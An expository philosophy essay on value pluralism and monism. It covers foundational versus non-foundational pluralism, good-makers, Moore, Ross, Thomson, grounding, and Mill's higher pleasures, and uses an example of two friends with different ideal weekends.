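# Foundational and Non-Foundational Value Pluralism, and Values That Different People Realise Differently

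## Many goods and the question of what makes them good

Value pluralism is the view that several different things are fundamentally valuable, and value monism is the view that only one is. Everyday talk sounds pluralist, since people speak of happiness, liberty and friendship as good things to have. Philosophers disagree about whether these are separate values or reduce to a single one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) calls a "supervalue". The dispute goes back at least to Plato's *Philebus*, where Heathwood's *Monism and Pluralism about Value* (2015) begins. In the dialogue, Philebus takes pleasure to be the good and Socrates takes it to be thought, intelligence and related things, so both are monists. Someone who thought that pleasure and knowledge are both good, neither merely for the sake of the other, would be a pluralist.

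After a working week, Ana is happiest alone at a cabin with no phone signal, where she reads by the stove, walks a little and speaks to nobody until Sunday. Her friend Ben is happiest at a Saturday night party in a crowded flat, shouting over the music at people he half knows. When they tried each other's weekend, Ana left the party after an hour with a headache, and Ben was restless at the cabin by dusk and miserable the next morning.

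One description of the pair is that Ana values quiet and Ben values company, which are two different goods. Another is that both value happiness, and the cabin and the party are only means to it. Nothing they do on an ordinary weekend shows which description is right, since both imply, for different reasons, that Ana should have the cabin and Ben the party. The second description also depends on the assumption that Ana by the stove and Ben in the crowd are in the same condition, which is not obvious.

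### Ends, means and parts

Ana's car starting on Friday evening is good because it gets her to the cabin, and getting there is good because the cabin is quiet. Asked what is good about quiet, Ana might say that it makes her happy, and asked what is good about being happy, she might say that it just is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) has a similar chain, from helping people in need to their being pleased, with the usual conclusion that if one thing gets its goodness from a second, and the second from a third, the chain has to stop at something good for its own sake. Such a thing has intrinsic value. The car has instrumental value, because its goodness comes from what it brings about. A hedonist would expect the chain to continue past quiet to happiness, as Ana's does, but a pluralist might have stopped at quiet.

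Christine Korsgaard pointed out that the word "intrinsic" conflates two ideas, being valuable as an end and being valuable because of what a thing is like in itself, apart from its relations to anything else. Her example was a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which might be valuable as an end and yet owe that value to the part it plays in someone's life. In the debate over pluralism, "intrinsic" means valuable as an end, whatever the source of the value.

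Some things are good as ends because of what they contain. Ana's weekend as a whole would be good for her even if it led to nothing afterwards, but it is good because of the hours she spends reading and walking. Heathwood calls this derivative intrinsic value. His example is a whole life, which is good for the person who lives it because of what it contains. Basic intrinsic value is the value a thing has as an end when neither its effects nor the value of its parts explains that value.

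Anyone who thinks that values add up has a practical reason to distinguish basic values from others, because counting only the basic ones avoids double counting. Suppose a whole contains three independent goods, worth 10, 20 and 30. The natural total is 60. But each pair of these goods is also part of the whole, and the pairs are worth 30, 40 and 50. Counting them as well would bring the total to 180.

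Monists and pluralists disagree only about basic intrinsic value. Both accept that many kinds of things have instrumental value, since cars, invitations and a good night's sleep can all lead to the same end. A list of things that benefit people therefore cannot settle the dispute until we ask whether each item's benefit is basic. In *Happiness and Well-Being*, Heathwood recommends testing this by imagining that a person gets the thing without its usual effects and accompaniments. For example, someone wins the lottery but loses every penny in a foolish investment, someone with no teeth visits the dentist every six months, or someone who wants to be left alone is forced into a hug. The thing does not seem to benefit the person in any of these cases, which suggests that its value is derivative.

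We can test quiet the same way by imagining that Ana has the silent cabin but lies awake worrying about her job, so that she neither rests nor enjoys the weekend. If the weekend did her no good, that is a reason to think quiet is valuable only for what usually comes with it. Someone who thinks it still did her a little good has taken a first step towards pluralism. The test depends on each person's judgement, and it probably misses what a thing adds only in combination with other things. G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher who proposed a similar test (imagining the thing in complete isolation), also held that a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts. He thought that awareness of a beautiful object is very good, though the awareness alone and the object alone are worth little. Quiet might likewise be worth nothing in a wretched weekend and still add something to a pleasant one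 that the pleasure does not account for.

### What is good, and what makes it good

William Frankena, an American moral philosopher, held that a theory of well-being should answer two questions: which things are good for people as ends, and what makes them good. The answer to the first is a set of bearers of value, such as Ana's weekend or Ben's party. The answer to the second is a good-maker, the feature that explains why a bearer is good. The value property is distinct from both and is the goodness itself. A hedonist would analyse the example differently from a pluralist who counts quiet and company as basic goods.

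| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer of value | a weekend at the cabin | an evening at the party |
| Good-maker, for the hedonist | its being pleasant | its being pleasant |
| Good-maker, for the pluralist | its being quiet | its being spent in company |
| Value property | its being good for Ana | its being good for Ben |

An end is still an end when we name its good-maker, the feature that makes it good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intrinsic value distinguishes two senses of "because". The car is good because it leads to something else that is good. Ana's hour by the stove is good because it is pleasant, which is a plain psychological fact about the hour and not a second good that it serves. Most philosophers think that even the most basic value rests on ordinary features in this way.

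Being good for someone and being good without qualification look like different value properties, since a villain's health might be good for him without being a good thing. Moore thought that talk of "my own good" could only mean that my having something is good without qualification. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, accepted both properties and defined neither in terms of the other. He still thought that only one sort of thing is good, so monism about which things are good is compatible with believing in two kinds of goodness.

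Roughly, monism about well-being is the view that exactly one kind of thing is basically good for people, and pluralism is the view that more than one is, with none getting all its value from the others. James Griffin's typical pluralist list includes accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations. A list can be shortened and still be pluralist. W. D. Ross, who listed what is good without qualification, left out aesthetic enjoyment because he saw it as a blend of pleasure and insight, and his list already included pleasure and knowledge.

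The problem with the approximation is the word "thing". Almost everyone accepts that many things bear value, and a monist can accept Griffin's list. A perfectionist, who thinks that a good life consists in developing the traits that belong to human nature, might list the same five items and say that each is good because it perfects human nature. Heathwood points out that this theory is monist, since it contains a single good-maker. For the typical pluralist, each item is its own good-maker, and friendship is good for people simply because it is friendship. Pluralism is non-foundational when there are many goods at the level of choice but one underlying value explains them all. Foundational pluralists think that there are several values at the most basic level.

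### Well-being, happiness and preference

So far, the example has concerned what is good for Ana or for Ben. How good a life is for the person who lives it is that person's well-being, or welfare. This is narrower than the idea of a good life. Heathwood imagines Korva, a student who loves meat and learns of strong moral reasons, which he stipulates are sound, against buying it from factory farms. In one future she keeps eating it and rarely thinks about the matter. In the other she gives it up, enjoys her meals less, sees less of her friends and loses some of her health. The first future is better for Korva, but the second is morally better, so how good a life is for someone must be distinct from how morally good it is.

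Happiness is a psychological condition. The view that well-being consists only of happiness is a contested theory, so a survey that finds the residents of a city unusually happy does not by itself show that they lead the best lives. But utilitarians from Jeremy Bentham onwards have sometimes used "happiness" to mean the whole balance of good and bad things in a life. In that sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* notes, a person who was miserable for most of their life could still be said to have had a happy life.

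A preference is a ranking of one option over another. Economists turned to preferences because choices can reveal them, whereas pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to measure. But people sometimes prefer things that will do them no good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, a person prefers to drink the liquid in a glass because they think it is beer, but it is actually strong acid.

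The three notions can come apart in a single evening. Suppose Ben turns forty and Ana goes to his party, knowing that she would have been happier at the cabin. She preferred the party and was less happy for it. Was the evening good for her? That depends on the theory of well-being:

- Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the balance of pleasure over pain, and on that view Ana lost by going.
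- Desire theorists hold that it consists in getting what one wants, and Ana, who wanted most of all to be at her friend's birthday, gained.
- Objective list theorists hold that some things, friendship and knowledge among them, benefit people in their own right and not merely as sources of pleasure or satisfied desire, so the friendship counts in the evening's favour whatever else does.

The division comes from Derek Parfit and is now standard, though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* proposes a broader classification to replace it. Parfit's division can hide how close two theories are. If Ana wanted only pleasant experiences, a hedonist and a desire theorist could agree about everything that is good for her. They would still disagree about what makes those experiences good for her. The hedonist would say it is their pleasantness, and the desire theorist would say it is the fact that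 she wanted them.

### Three views that pluralism resembles

A pluralist need not be a relativist, who holds, roughly, that value judgements are true only relative to a culture or a person. One can believe that quiet and company are both good, and that anyone who denies it is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pluralism describes the view as independent of any particular theory about the status of value judgements. Susan Wolf has argued that one kind of pluralism allows for a moderate relativism, but that does not mean it entails relativism.

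"Value pluralism" is also the name of a political doctrine about how far a state may restrict people in living by their own values. Some liberals base that doctrine on the claim that moral values are irreducibly many. Others defend toleration on different grounds, and a hedonist could too. A hedonist who thought that people generally know best what makes them happy would have an excellent reason to let them live as they choose.

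Pluralism is also distinct from disagreement about what is good. Philebus and Socrates disagreed completely, yet both were monists, while all the members of a society could agree on a list of five basic goods and all be pluralists. Isaiah Berlin, the best-known pluralist of the twentieth century, observed in *The Pursuit of the Ideal* that values can clash within a single person, and that it does not follow that some are true and others false. Ana, for example, is torn between the cabin and Ben's birthday but disagrees with nobody. A monist and a pluralist would dispute whether her conflict is between two basic values or between two sources of one basic value.

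### One basic value, several guides to action

Even if happiness is the only basic value, it does not follow that people should make every decision by thinking about happiness. Moral philosophers distinguish the criterion of right action, which states what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is the method people use to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialism quotes Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, who all deny that people must have the general happiness in mind whenever they act or judge. Similarly, total return makes an investment a good one, but an investor may still do best by buying an index fund without comparing the expected returns of individual investments.

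There are two reasons for the gap. First, people who try to work out the consequences of each act make mistakes, often in their own favour, and may do worse than if they had kept to simple rules. The second reason is the paradox of hedonism. People who aim directly at pleasure tend not to get it, because they cannot lose themselves in what they are doing. If Ana sat by the stove checking every few minutes whether she was enjoying her book, she would enjoy it less. For the sake of happiness, a hedonist may therefore advise her to care about quiet, reading and Ben as if each mattered in its own right.

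The advice is more pressing in friendship. Critics of utilitarianism complain that people who subordinate every motive to the greater good become estranged from those they love. Ben would have some cause to feel hurt if he learned that Ana came to his birthday because she had calculated that it would do the most good. In one reply, Peter Railton describes a "sophisticated consequentialist", who, as *The Alienation Objection* explains, is committed to leading an objectively consequentialist life but is not much concerned to think like a consequentialist.

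Even a criterion that people seldom consult can help them choose between habits and correct them. If always taking the quiet option left Ana lonely after ten years, the hedonist would tell her to change that habit for the sake of her happiness.

All this weakens one argument that pluralists draw from experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites empirical work by Gill and Nichols from 2008 to support the claim that people experience ethical values as irreducibly many. A monist can accept such findings, since people who had learned to care about quiet, friendship and honesty separately would report that experience even if happiness were the only reason to care about any of them. However, because the monist's theory fits deliberation in terms of many values as easily as deliberation in terms of one, neither kind of deliberation supports it.

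## Two levels of pluralism, and where the line between them falls

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on value pluralism, Elinor Mason defines foundational pluralism as the view that there are "plural moral values at the most basic level". On this view, no single value includes all the others, goodness is not a single property, and no single principle covers everything we ought to do. She defines non-foundational pluralism as the view that there are "plural values at the level of choice", but that we can understand them in terms of their "contribution to one more fundamental value". A hedonist who thinks quiet and company are both worth having, but only because they bring happiness, is a non-foundational pluralist.

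The three parts of the first definition need not go together. A philosopher could hold that goodness is one property but that there are many independent principles of action. Another could hold that many things are good in their own right but that we should follow a single principle, to bring about as much good as possible. Mason gives no general rule for classifying people who meet one part of the definition but not another, and these include some of the best-known pluralists.

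She has changed both the name and the definition of the second level. In the 2006 text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she separated foundational pluralism, normative pluralism and decision procedural pluralism, which concerns how to deliberate. She defined normative pluralism as a view that posits many bearers of value "but is monist at the foundation". In the 2011 revision, she kept the name but dropped the requirement of monism, so that normative pluralism posited only that there are many bearers of value, which she added almost everyone accepts. By 2018 the term "non-foundational pluralism" was in use in the entry's *Notes to Value Pluralism*. The 2023 text has only two levels and mentions deliberation only in passing, though James Griffin is still called a "normative pluralist" in a 2023 note.

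Under the 2006 wording, nobody could be a pluralist at both levels, because a normative pluralist had to be a monist at the foundational level. Under the 2011 wording, someone who thinks that quiet and company are both basic goods is a pluralist at both levels, since she also believes in many bearers of value. The 2023 text contains both ideas. Its definition of non-foundational pluralism requires a single, more fundamental value, but a few paragraphs later non-foundational pluralism is again the view that there are many bearers of value. The definition is the better guide, because almost everyone accepts that there are many bearers of value, so that view does little to distinguish one position from another.

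### Good things, good-makers and kinds of goodness

Frankena, and more recently Roger Crisp, distinguished listing what is good from explaining why it is good. This distinction offers one way to tell the two levels apart. By this test, Heathwood counts a theory that lists a dozen rational aims as monist, like the perfectionist's theory, if each aim is good because it is a rational aim.

Counting good things, without explaining why they are good, doesn't distinguish pluralism from monism. Miles Tucker points out in *Two Kinds of Value Pluralism* that if pluralism were the view that more than one thing is intrinsically good, everyone would be a pluralist, because even a pessimist must admit that more than one life is good. Counting kinds of good thing has the same problem, because lives, outcomes and whole possible worlds are different kinds of thing, and on any plausible theory at least one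 of each is good.

Tucker therefore counts good-making properties. He defines them as the members of the smallest set S such that, for anything intrinsically good, either

- it is good because it has one of the properties in S, or
- it is good because it has a part that has one of the properties in S.

Everything on a hedonist's list of good things is either an episode of pleasure or something larger, such as a life, that contains episodes of pleasure. The hedonist needs only one property, being an episode of pleasure, to explain why each entry is on the list, so S has one member and hedonism is a form of monism. Moore needs several properties, because he includes some things for their pleasure, others for their beauty, and others because they are certain kinds of relationship.

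Tucker uses "weak pluralism" for the view that there is more than one good-making property. Strong pluralism is the view that there are at least two irreducible kinds of intrinsic goodness. Its defenders often cite Aristotle's contrast between goodness and whiteness. Whiteness is the same in snow and in white lead, but honour, wisdom and pleasure are good in different ways, so each has a kind of goodness that the others lack.

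Tucker reads Mason as saying that a value is irreducible when it cannot be analysed at all, and objects that this confuses two issues. Franz Brentano, an Austrian philosopher, believed in one kind of intrinsic goodness and hoped to analyse it as whatever it is fitting to love. On the definition Tucker attributes to Mason, Brentano would be neither a monist nor a pluralist, although he is plainly a monist about kinds of goodness. Tucker instead requires that no kind of goodness be analysable in terms of another. Mason has taken up the point in her notes.

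Heathwood distinguishes three kinds of pluralism. Pluralism about value properties is the view that there are several irreducible sorts of value. Ralf Bader, for example, reads Kant as a dualist about moral and prudential value. Substantive pluralism is the view that several kinds of thing have a single value property, such as being good for someone, at the basic level. Radical pluralism combines the two. On this view, a loving relationship has one kind of value for the person in it and a great achievement has another, and Ana's quiet and Ben's company would each have a different kind of value.

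Heathwood is unsure whether radical pluralism is coherent. If a relationship and an achievement both make a life better, they seem to share that property, so there would be one general kind of well-being value after all. He also notes that someone could believe in many kinds of goodness but only one good-maker. Brentano thought it absurd to measure the pleasure of a Beethoven symphony as some multiple of the pleasure of a good cigar. A hedonist who agreed might say that the two pleasures are good in different ways, but that each is good because it is pleasant.

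Ruth Chang, another philosopher of plural values, uses different names for the two kinds of pluralism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy note on terminology, what Mason calls foundational pluralism is Chang's "reductive" or "metaphysical" pluralism, and what Mason calls non-foundational pluralism is Chang's "nonreductive" pluralism. One would expect the opposite, since foundational pluralists deny that values reduce to a single value. Either the note has the names reversed, or "reductive" means only that the view is about reduction, whichever side it takes. The terms "foundational" and "non-foundational" are less likely to confuse readers.

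### Moore as the test case

G. E. Moore thought that the greatest goods are personal affection and the appreciation of beauty. He also gave some value to the mere existence of beautiful things and, with less confidence, to mere consciousness. But he held that goodness itself is a single property without parts, which good things have in different degrees. He argued that for any descriptive property, such as being conducive to pleasure, we can still sensibly ask whether it is good, so goodness cannot be that property.

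Mason classes Moore as a foundational monist, because Moore holds that all good things share a single property, goodness. Heathwood classes him as a pluralist about what is good without qualification, because Moore holds that several kinds of thing are basically good. In the table, Moore falls between a simple hedonist and Michael Stocker, a prominent defender of the view that there are many kinds of goodness.

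| | Good-makers | Kinds of goodness | Mason | Heathwood | Tucker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple hedonist | one | one | foundational monist | substantive monist | monist in both senses |
| Moore | several | one | foundational monist | substantive pluralist | weak pluralist only |
| Stocker | several | several | foundational pluralist | radical pluralist | strong pluralist |

The two verdicts in the row for Moore don't contradict each other, because they answer different questions. If one person lives on wages, another on rent and a third on a pension, all paid in pounds, they have three sources of income but one currency. Mason's verdict is like the count of currencies, while Heathwood's is like the count of sources.

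For most purposes the question about good-makers is the better one. If Ana asks what is good about friendship, telling her that friendship has goodness doesn't help, because that is what she wanted explained. "It makes you happy" might be false, but it is an explanation. For this reason, Mason's own definition of non-foundational pluralism fits the hedonist much better than it fits Moore. Quiet can contribute to Ana's happiness, whereas for Moore affection is simply good and does not contribute to some further thing, goodness.

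Counting value properties also makes Moore and the hedonist the same kind of monist, which obscures their disagreement about particular cases. For example, Moore thought a world full of beautiful things would have some value even with nobody in it to enjoy them, while a hedonist must say it would have none.

From here on, foundational pluralism is the view that there are several basic good-makers, none of which derives its power to make things good from another or from a common one. On this usage, Moore is a foundational pluralist who believes in a single value property, and Mason's description of him as a foundational monist refers to that property. Hedonists and perfectionists with long lists of goods are still non-foundational pluralists.

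### Ross and Thomson

W. D. Ross is harder to classify on Mason's account than on one that counts good-makers. He is famous for his list of prima facie duties, such as keeping promises, each of which binds us unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. He also listed four intrinsic goods: virtue, deserved or innocent pleasure, the distribution of pleasure and pain according to virtue and vice, and knowledge.

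In 2006 Mason called Ross a foundational monist, on the grounds that most readers take him to agree with Moore that goodness is a single property. She found this interesting because philosophers use the phrase "Ross-style pluralism" to mean the idea that there are irreducibly many principles. In the 2011 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she instead called him a foundational pluralist, "in a rather complex way". She still thought that Ross's good things share a property that makes them good, but she now based her classification on the facts that his duties have nothing in common and that neither rightness nor goodness reduces to the other. She was now mainly applying the part of her definition about a single principle of action, rather than the part about a single property of goodness that she had relied on in 2006.

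Ross's list of goods is foundationally plural whichever edition we follow, provided that we count good-makers. He argues for it by comparing pairs of imaginary universes. The universes in one pair contain equal pleasure, but the people in one are thoroughly virtuous and those in the other are vicious. The universes in another pair contain equal virtue, but pleasure is widespread in one and pain in the other. Ross expected us to think one universe better than the other in each pair. If we do, neither virtue nor pleasure can account for the whole value of the other. A hedonist can only resist by denying that the virtuous universe is better, or by suspecting that we have failed to imagine the pleasures as equal, since virtue so often produces pleasure.

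Judith Jarvis Thomson attacked Moore's starting point by arguing that all goodness is goodness in a way. We call a fountain pen, a logic book and a film good, and we mean something different each time. Moore offered "Books are good" as an answer, though a false one, to the question of what is good. Thomson asked what anyone could mean by it. Some books are bad to read and some are bad for children, but nobody would insist that certain books are just plain bad things. She also rejected the suggestion that goodness is the property of being good in one way or another, because those ways differ too much for that property to be interesting.

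Mason lists Thomson as a foundational pluralist, which follows from the requirement that there be no one property of goodness. Heathwood, by contrast, sets aside judgements such as "This is a good umbrella" and keeps two notions, being good for someone and being good without qualification. Of these two notions, Thomson rejects the second, so on his classification she is a monist about value properties, as is Thomas Hobbes.

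Thomson's argument against Moore is weaker than it seems. "Books are good" sounds odd, but Heathwood's example, "It's a good thing that the forest didn't burn down", does not, and it does not seem to mean that the forest's survival is good for reading or good as a tool. Richard Arneson has defended Moore similarly, arguing that one option can simply contain more goodness than another. Thomson's argument also does not settle how many things are basically good for people. Being good for Ana is one of the ways of being good, and a hedonist could accept everything Thomson says about pens and films while holding that only pleasure is good in that way. Her pluralism is about value properties, so it leaves open whether foundational pluralism is true in the sense that counts good-makers.

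### Whether grounding settles the cases

All these accounts rely on the idea that one value can be more basic than another. Christian Blum's *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism* (2023) explains this idea through grounding, the relation in which one fact holds in virtue of another. A glass is fragile in virtue of its molecular structure, and a conflict is a civil war in virtue of being an armed struggle between domestic groups. Grounding differs from causation in that the civil war consists in the struggle, rather than being a separate, later event that the struggle brings about.

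Nothing grounds itself. If A grounds B, then B does not ground A, and if B also grounds C, then A grounds C. A ground can be full or partial. For example, having a true belief partly grounds a person's knowing something, but on one common theory knowledge also requires that a reliable process produced the belief.

On Blum's account, a value is fundamental when no other value grounds it. This definition is neutral about whether values are grounded in natural facts, because it rules out only grounding in other values. Many philosophers think all values are ultimately grounded in natural facts, and under Blum's definition they can still be monists or pluralists. If a fundamental value had to have no ground at all, they could be neither, because they would have to deny that any value is fundamental.

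The definition helps with broad words. Mason warns that "well-being" may be shorthand for a group of things, such as pleasure, health and a sense of achievement, and that a theory on which well-being is the only value may be monist in name only. This is because, if these things are values and Ana's life goes well in virtue of them, they ground her well-being rather than the other way round, so well-being is not a fundamental value.

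Blum makes the same point with Chang's example of a philosophy department choosing between two candidates. One is very original but knows little history of philosophy, and the other is quite unoriginal but slightly better on the history. The department wants the more talented philosopher. Originality and historical sensitivity both help make someone a talented philosopher, but nobody is original in virtue of being a talented philosopher. Philosophical talent, the broad value, is therefore less fundamental than the narrow values it covers. Blum uses this result to defend a view about how to compare values, but the result also shows that having one word for every good thing is not enough to establish monism.

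Moore is harder to classify. Blum counts him as a monist, and writes that for a Moorean monist a thing is beautiful in virtue of being good. This seems backwards. Moore's list is much more naturally read to mean that a painting is good in virtue of being beautiful, and both can't be true, since grounding runs in only one direction. Suppose beauty grounds goodness. If beauty is itself a value, then goodness is grounded in another value and so isn't fundamental. Beauty and affection are, which makes Moore a pluralist by Blum's own definition. If beauty is only an ordinary feature of paintings, like their size, then goodness is the only value left and Moore is a monist.

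Grounding alone therefore does not settle the case of Moore. We first have to decide whether "a value" means the property of being good or a feature that makes things good (a good-maker), which is the choice that separated Mason from Heathwood. If we choose good-makers, we can easily adapt Blum's idea and call a good-maker basic when no other good-maker explains why it makes things good. Friendship fails this test for the perfectionist, who holds that it makes a life good only because it perfects human nature, but passes for Griffin's typical pluralist.

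### How many kinds of good there are

We still need to know when two good-makers are really one. Heathwood raises a puzzle about this for both monists and pluralists. Hedonists say that pleasure is the only good, but intellectual, aesthetic and gustatory pleasures are different kinds of thing, so perhaps hedonism is a form of pluralism. A pluralist, in turn, might think that pleasure and knowledge are both basic goods. But being an instance of either pleasure or knowledge looks like a kind too, so perhaps this pluralist believes in only one kind of good and is a monist.

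He answers by looking for the deepest good-maker in each case. Suppose one person enjoys a cup of coffee and another enjoys finishing a proof in logic. A hedonist will say that both states are good because they are pleasures. For Heathwood, adding that the coffee drinker's pleasure is gustatory does no more to explain why it is good than adding that it happened on a Tuesday. If pleasure and knowledge are both basic goods, the coffee drinker's state is good because it is pleasant, not because it is either pleasant or a piece of knowledge. Hedonism therefore has one deepest good-maker, and the theory with pleasure and knowledge has two.

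The part of the answer about "pleasure or knowledge" is convincing, because joining a list of values with "or" does not turn pluralism into monism. Tucker gives a general reason for this. A thing has an either-or property only because it has at least one of the properties joined by "or", so the explanation cannot stop at the either-or property. In Blum's terms, something that is white or square may be so entirely in virtue of being white.

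The argument against splitting pleasure is weaker. The comparison with Tuesday works because nobody thinks that the day of the week matters. Somebody who thinks that an intellectual pleasure is worth more than an equally intense pleasure of taste will deny that being intellectual is like falling on a Tuesday, as Mill presumably would. To test this, suppose Ana's evening by the stove and Ben's evening at the party are equally pleasant, and we swap quiet pleasure for noisy pleasure without changing anything else. If the swap never made an evening better or worse, the sort of pleasure would not help explain the evening's value. But whether people expect a difference depends on whether they already believe that the sort matters. Heathwood's answer shows what a hedonist has to claim in order to be a monist, but other arguments are needed to show whether the claim is true.

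Blum defends the unity of pleasure by comparing two relations between a general property and a particular one. A ball is coloured in virtue of being red, so the particular colour is more basic than the general property of being coloured. But a square is a rectangle with equal sides, and being a rectangle is part of what makes it a square, so here the general property is more basic. Blum thinks pleasures are like shapes. They all share a feeling of pleasantness, and each sort adds something further, such as the tinge of guilt in enjoying a trashy horror film. Pleasure is then more basic than its varieties, and hedonism remains monist. If pleasures were like colours, an experience would be a pleasure in virtue of being, say, the pleasure of eating ice cream, and the varieties would be more basic.

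Blum prefers the shapes because pleasures have pleasantness in common, and because it seems wrong to call an experience a pleasure in virtue of its being an ice cream pleasure. This will not persuade anyone who doubts that reading by a stove and shouting over music share a single feeling. Fred Feldman's theory gives the hedonist another way to unify pleasures, by treating pleasure as an attitude people take to things rather than a feeling the things produce. Either way, the number of basic goods in hedonism depends partly on the psychology of pleasure.

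Amounts of pleasure are a problem for the idea that the deepest explanation is always the one to count. Tucker imagines a philosopher who lists some things because they contain 10 units of pleasure and others because they contain 11. Nobody would call this philosopher a pluralist. But containing exactly 10 units seems to be a specific way of containing pleasure, as being red is a specific way of being coloured. If the more specific property is always more fundamental in such cases, the deepest good-makers are the exact amounts, and even the simplest hedonist has a different good-maker for every amount. Tucker avoids this by counting only the generic property, of which the exact amounts are degrees. This rule is sensible, but it is an addition to the idea of the deepest good-maker, since it requires ignoring mere differences in amount before asking which explanation is the deepest.

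A general word can also mislead in the other direction. In earlier editions of her entry, Mason asked whether milk is one thing. In one sense it is one thing, the nutritious liquid that female mammals produce. In another sense it is several, such as cow's milk, goat's milk and cat's milk, and people also speak of coconut milk and soya milk. A theory that took milk to be the only value would be hard to classify as monist or pluralist. Mason thinks friendship is very unlikely to be one thing, though there may be good reasons to keep the one word. The same difficulty affects principles. "Respect friendship" could be one principle about one thing, one principle about several things, or several principles.

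This leaves monists with a dilemma, which the 2023 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy text partly credits to Chang. The simpler a monist's account of the good, the less likely it is to explain why choices feel as complicated as they do. But if the monist makes the account more complex to explain this, it moves closer to pluralism. Mason thinks there may be fewer monist theories than there appear to be, but she does not conclude that the dispute is only about words, since there is no reason to rule out in advance that some value is really one thing.

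Pain raises a different counting problem for hedonism. In an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Mason observed that unhappiness is not merely the absence of happiness, since a person can be both happy and unhappy, and that a theory which treats unhappiness as a separate disvalue is pluralist. For Heathwood, however, a monist may believe in one basic good and one basic bad, and becomes a pluralist only by adding a second basic good or a second basic bad. His way of counting fits better with a definition in terms of good-makers, because pain does not make anything good. Suppose Ben had a splendid evening at his party but got a sore throat from it. A hedonist might call the evening good because it contained more pleasure than pain, which sounds like a further good-maker. Tucker denies that it is one, holding that the pleasure makes the evening good, the pain makes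 it worse, and "more pleasure than pain" is only a way of saying that the pleasure outweighed the pain.

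## Theories that are hard to place: Mill, desire satisfaction and lists of goods

On the simplest form of hedonism, the kind of pleasure makes no difference to its value. John Stuart Mill disagreed. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), he wrote that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things desirable as ends, but that some kinds of pleasure are more valuable than others. Earlier utilitarians had ranked the pleasures of the mind above those of the body because they last longer, cost less and are safer. Mill accepted these reasons, but he thought that mental pleasures were also of higher quality as pleasures.

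### Mill's competent judges

Mill explains the quality of pleasures by appealing to people who know both of the pleasures being compared. These judges must be equally able to enjoy both and must set aside any feeling that they have a duty to prefer one. For example, they might compare poetry with pushpin, a game that Bentham thought as good as poetry whenever it gave as much pleasure. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer poetry, it is the more desirable pleasure. If they would keep poetry even if it brought more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of pushpin that they could enjoy, it is superior in quality. When the judges disagree, the majority decides. Whether such a difference in quality is a sign of pluralism is a separate question.

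Mason explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pluralism that the number of ultimate values in Mill's theory depends on whether the expert judges discover that poetry is the better pleasure or make it better by preferring it. If they discover it, Mill can be read as believing in at least two ultimate goods, higher pleasure and lower pleasure. If their preference makes it better, there is one value, being preferred by expert judges, and many things that have it.

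In her notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Mason adds that the monist reading works only if the judges agree, and that it would be clearer with a single judge. Mill's majority rule does not entirely solve this problem. Suppose three judges rank three pleasures from best to worst. The first ranks them poetry, music, chess; the second, music, chess, poetry; and the third, chess, poetry, music. Majorities then prefer poetry to music, music to chess, and chess to poetry, so no pleasure is preferred to both of the others.

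Mill's wording supports both readings. He gives the judges' preference as the only possible answer to what makes one pleasure more valuable than another, which suggests that their preference creates the difference. But he also calls their preference "the test of quality", and he observes that nobody else could tell us which of two pains is the more acute. One pain can be more acute than another whatever the judges decide, so this comparison suggests that their preference only reveals a difference in value. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill’s Conception of Utility* (2010), compares the judges to a jury, which tries to find an answer that is already correct and can get it wrong.

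Mill's explanation of the preference also suggests discovery. He thinks people refuse to swap a human life for an animal's mainly out of a sense of dignity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill’s Moral and Political Philosophy* describes how T. H. Green, a Victorian critic of hedonism, used this against him. People who prefer a way of life because they see dignity in it are responding to a worth that it already has. Socrates made a similar point to Euthyphro, who had defined piety as what all the gods love. If the gods love pious acts because they are pious, their love cannot be what makes the acts pious. However, *Mill's Metaethical Non-cognitivism* (2017) argues that both readings face important difficulties and defends a third, "psychological" one.

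If the judges discover quality rather than determine it, whether Mill is a pluralist depends on what quality is. He is a pluralist only if it is a further basic good-maker alongside pleasantness. Quality might instead be a greater amount of pleasure, though that fits badly with the judges accepting more discontent to get it. Or it might be the exercise of distinctively human capacities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Mill favours this perfectionist reading as the most consistent one, and this reading would make him a monist whose basic good-maker is not pleasure.

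Several critics thought that Mill had to treat quality as a second value alongside pleasure. E. F. Carritt compared Mill's hedonist to someone who claims to care only about money but insists on earning it honestly, and who therefore cares about honesty too. Saunders replies with the example of someone who cares only about wine. This person might well choose a glass of excellent wine over a bottle of poor wine, and nobody would infer that they care about something besides wine. For Saunders, "quality" is shorthand for whatever features make a wine better, not an ingredient that better wine contains more of.

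We can tell the two characters apart by asking whether the extra feature matters to them on its own. Most people who care about honest money also care about honesty when no money is involved, whereas the wine lover does not care about the vintage of vinegar. For Mill, the test case would be someone who exercises her higher faculties on a long proof and takes no pleasure in it. If this exercise is good for her as an end, there is a second basic good besides pleasure. Mill says that only pleasure and freedom from pain are desirable as ends, which implies that the exercise is not good for her as an end.

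Heathwood reaches the same verdict more directly. He argues that on Mill's theory any pleasure, intellectual or sensory, is presumably good just because it is a pleasure. He does not discuss the judges, but his reason applies whether they discover or decide that poetry is better than pushpin. Both are already pleasures when the judges compare them, so pushpin is still good because it is pleasant.

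His reason does not explain why poetry is better than an equally intense session of pushpin. Tucker's rule that we should ignore differences in amount does not help either, since Mill's point is that quality is not an amount. Mill's theory therefore seems to include one feature that makes things good and another that affects how good they are. He is a monist if a good-maker is what explains why a thing is good at all, but a pluralist if everything that explains how much value a thing has counts as a good-maker. Heathwood admits that he does not know which answer is intuitive.

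### Desire as the source of value

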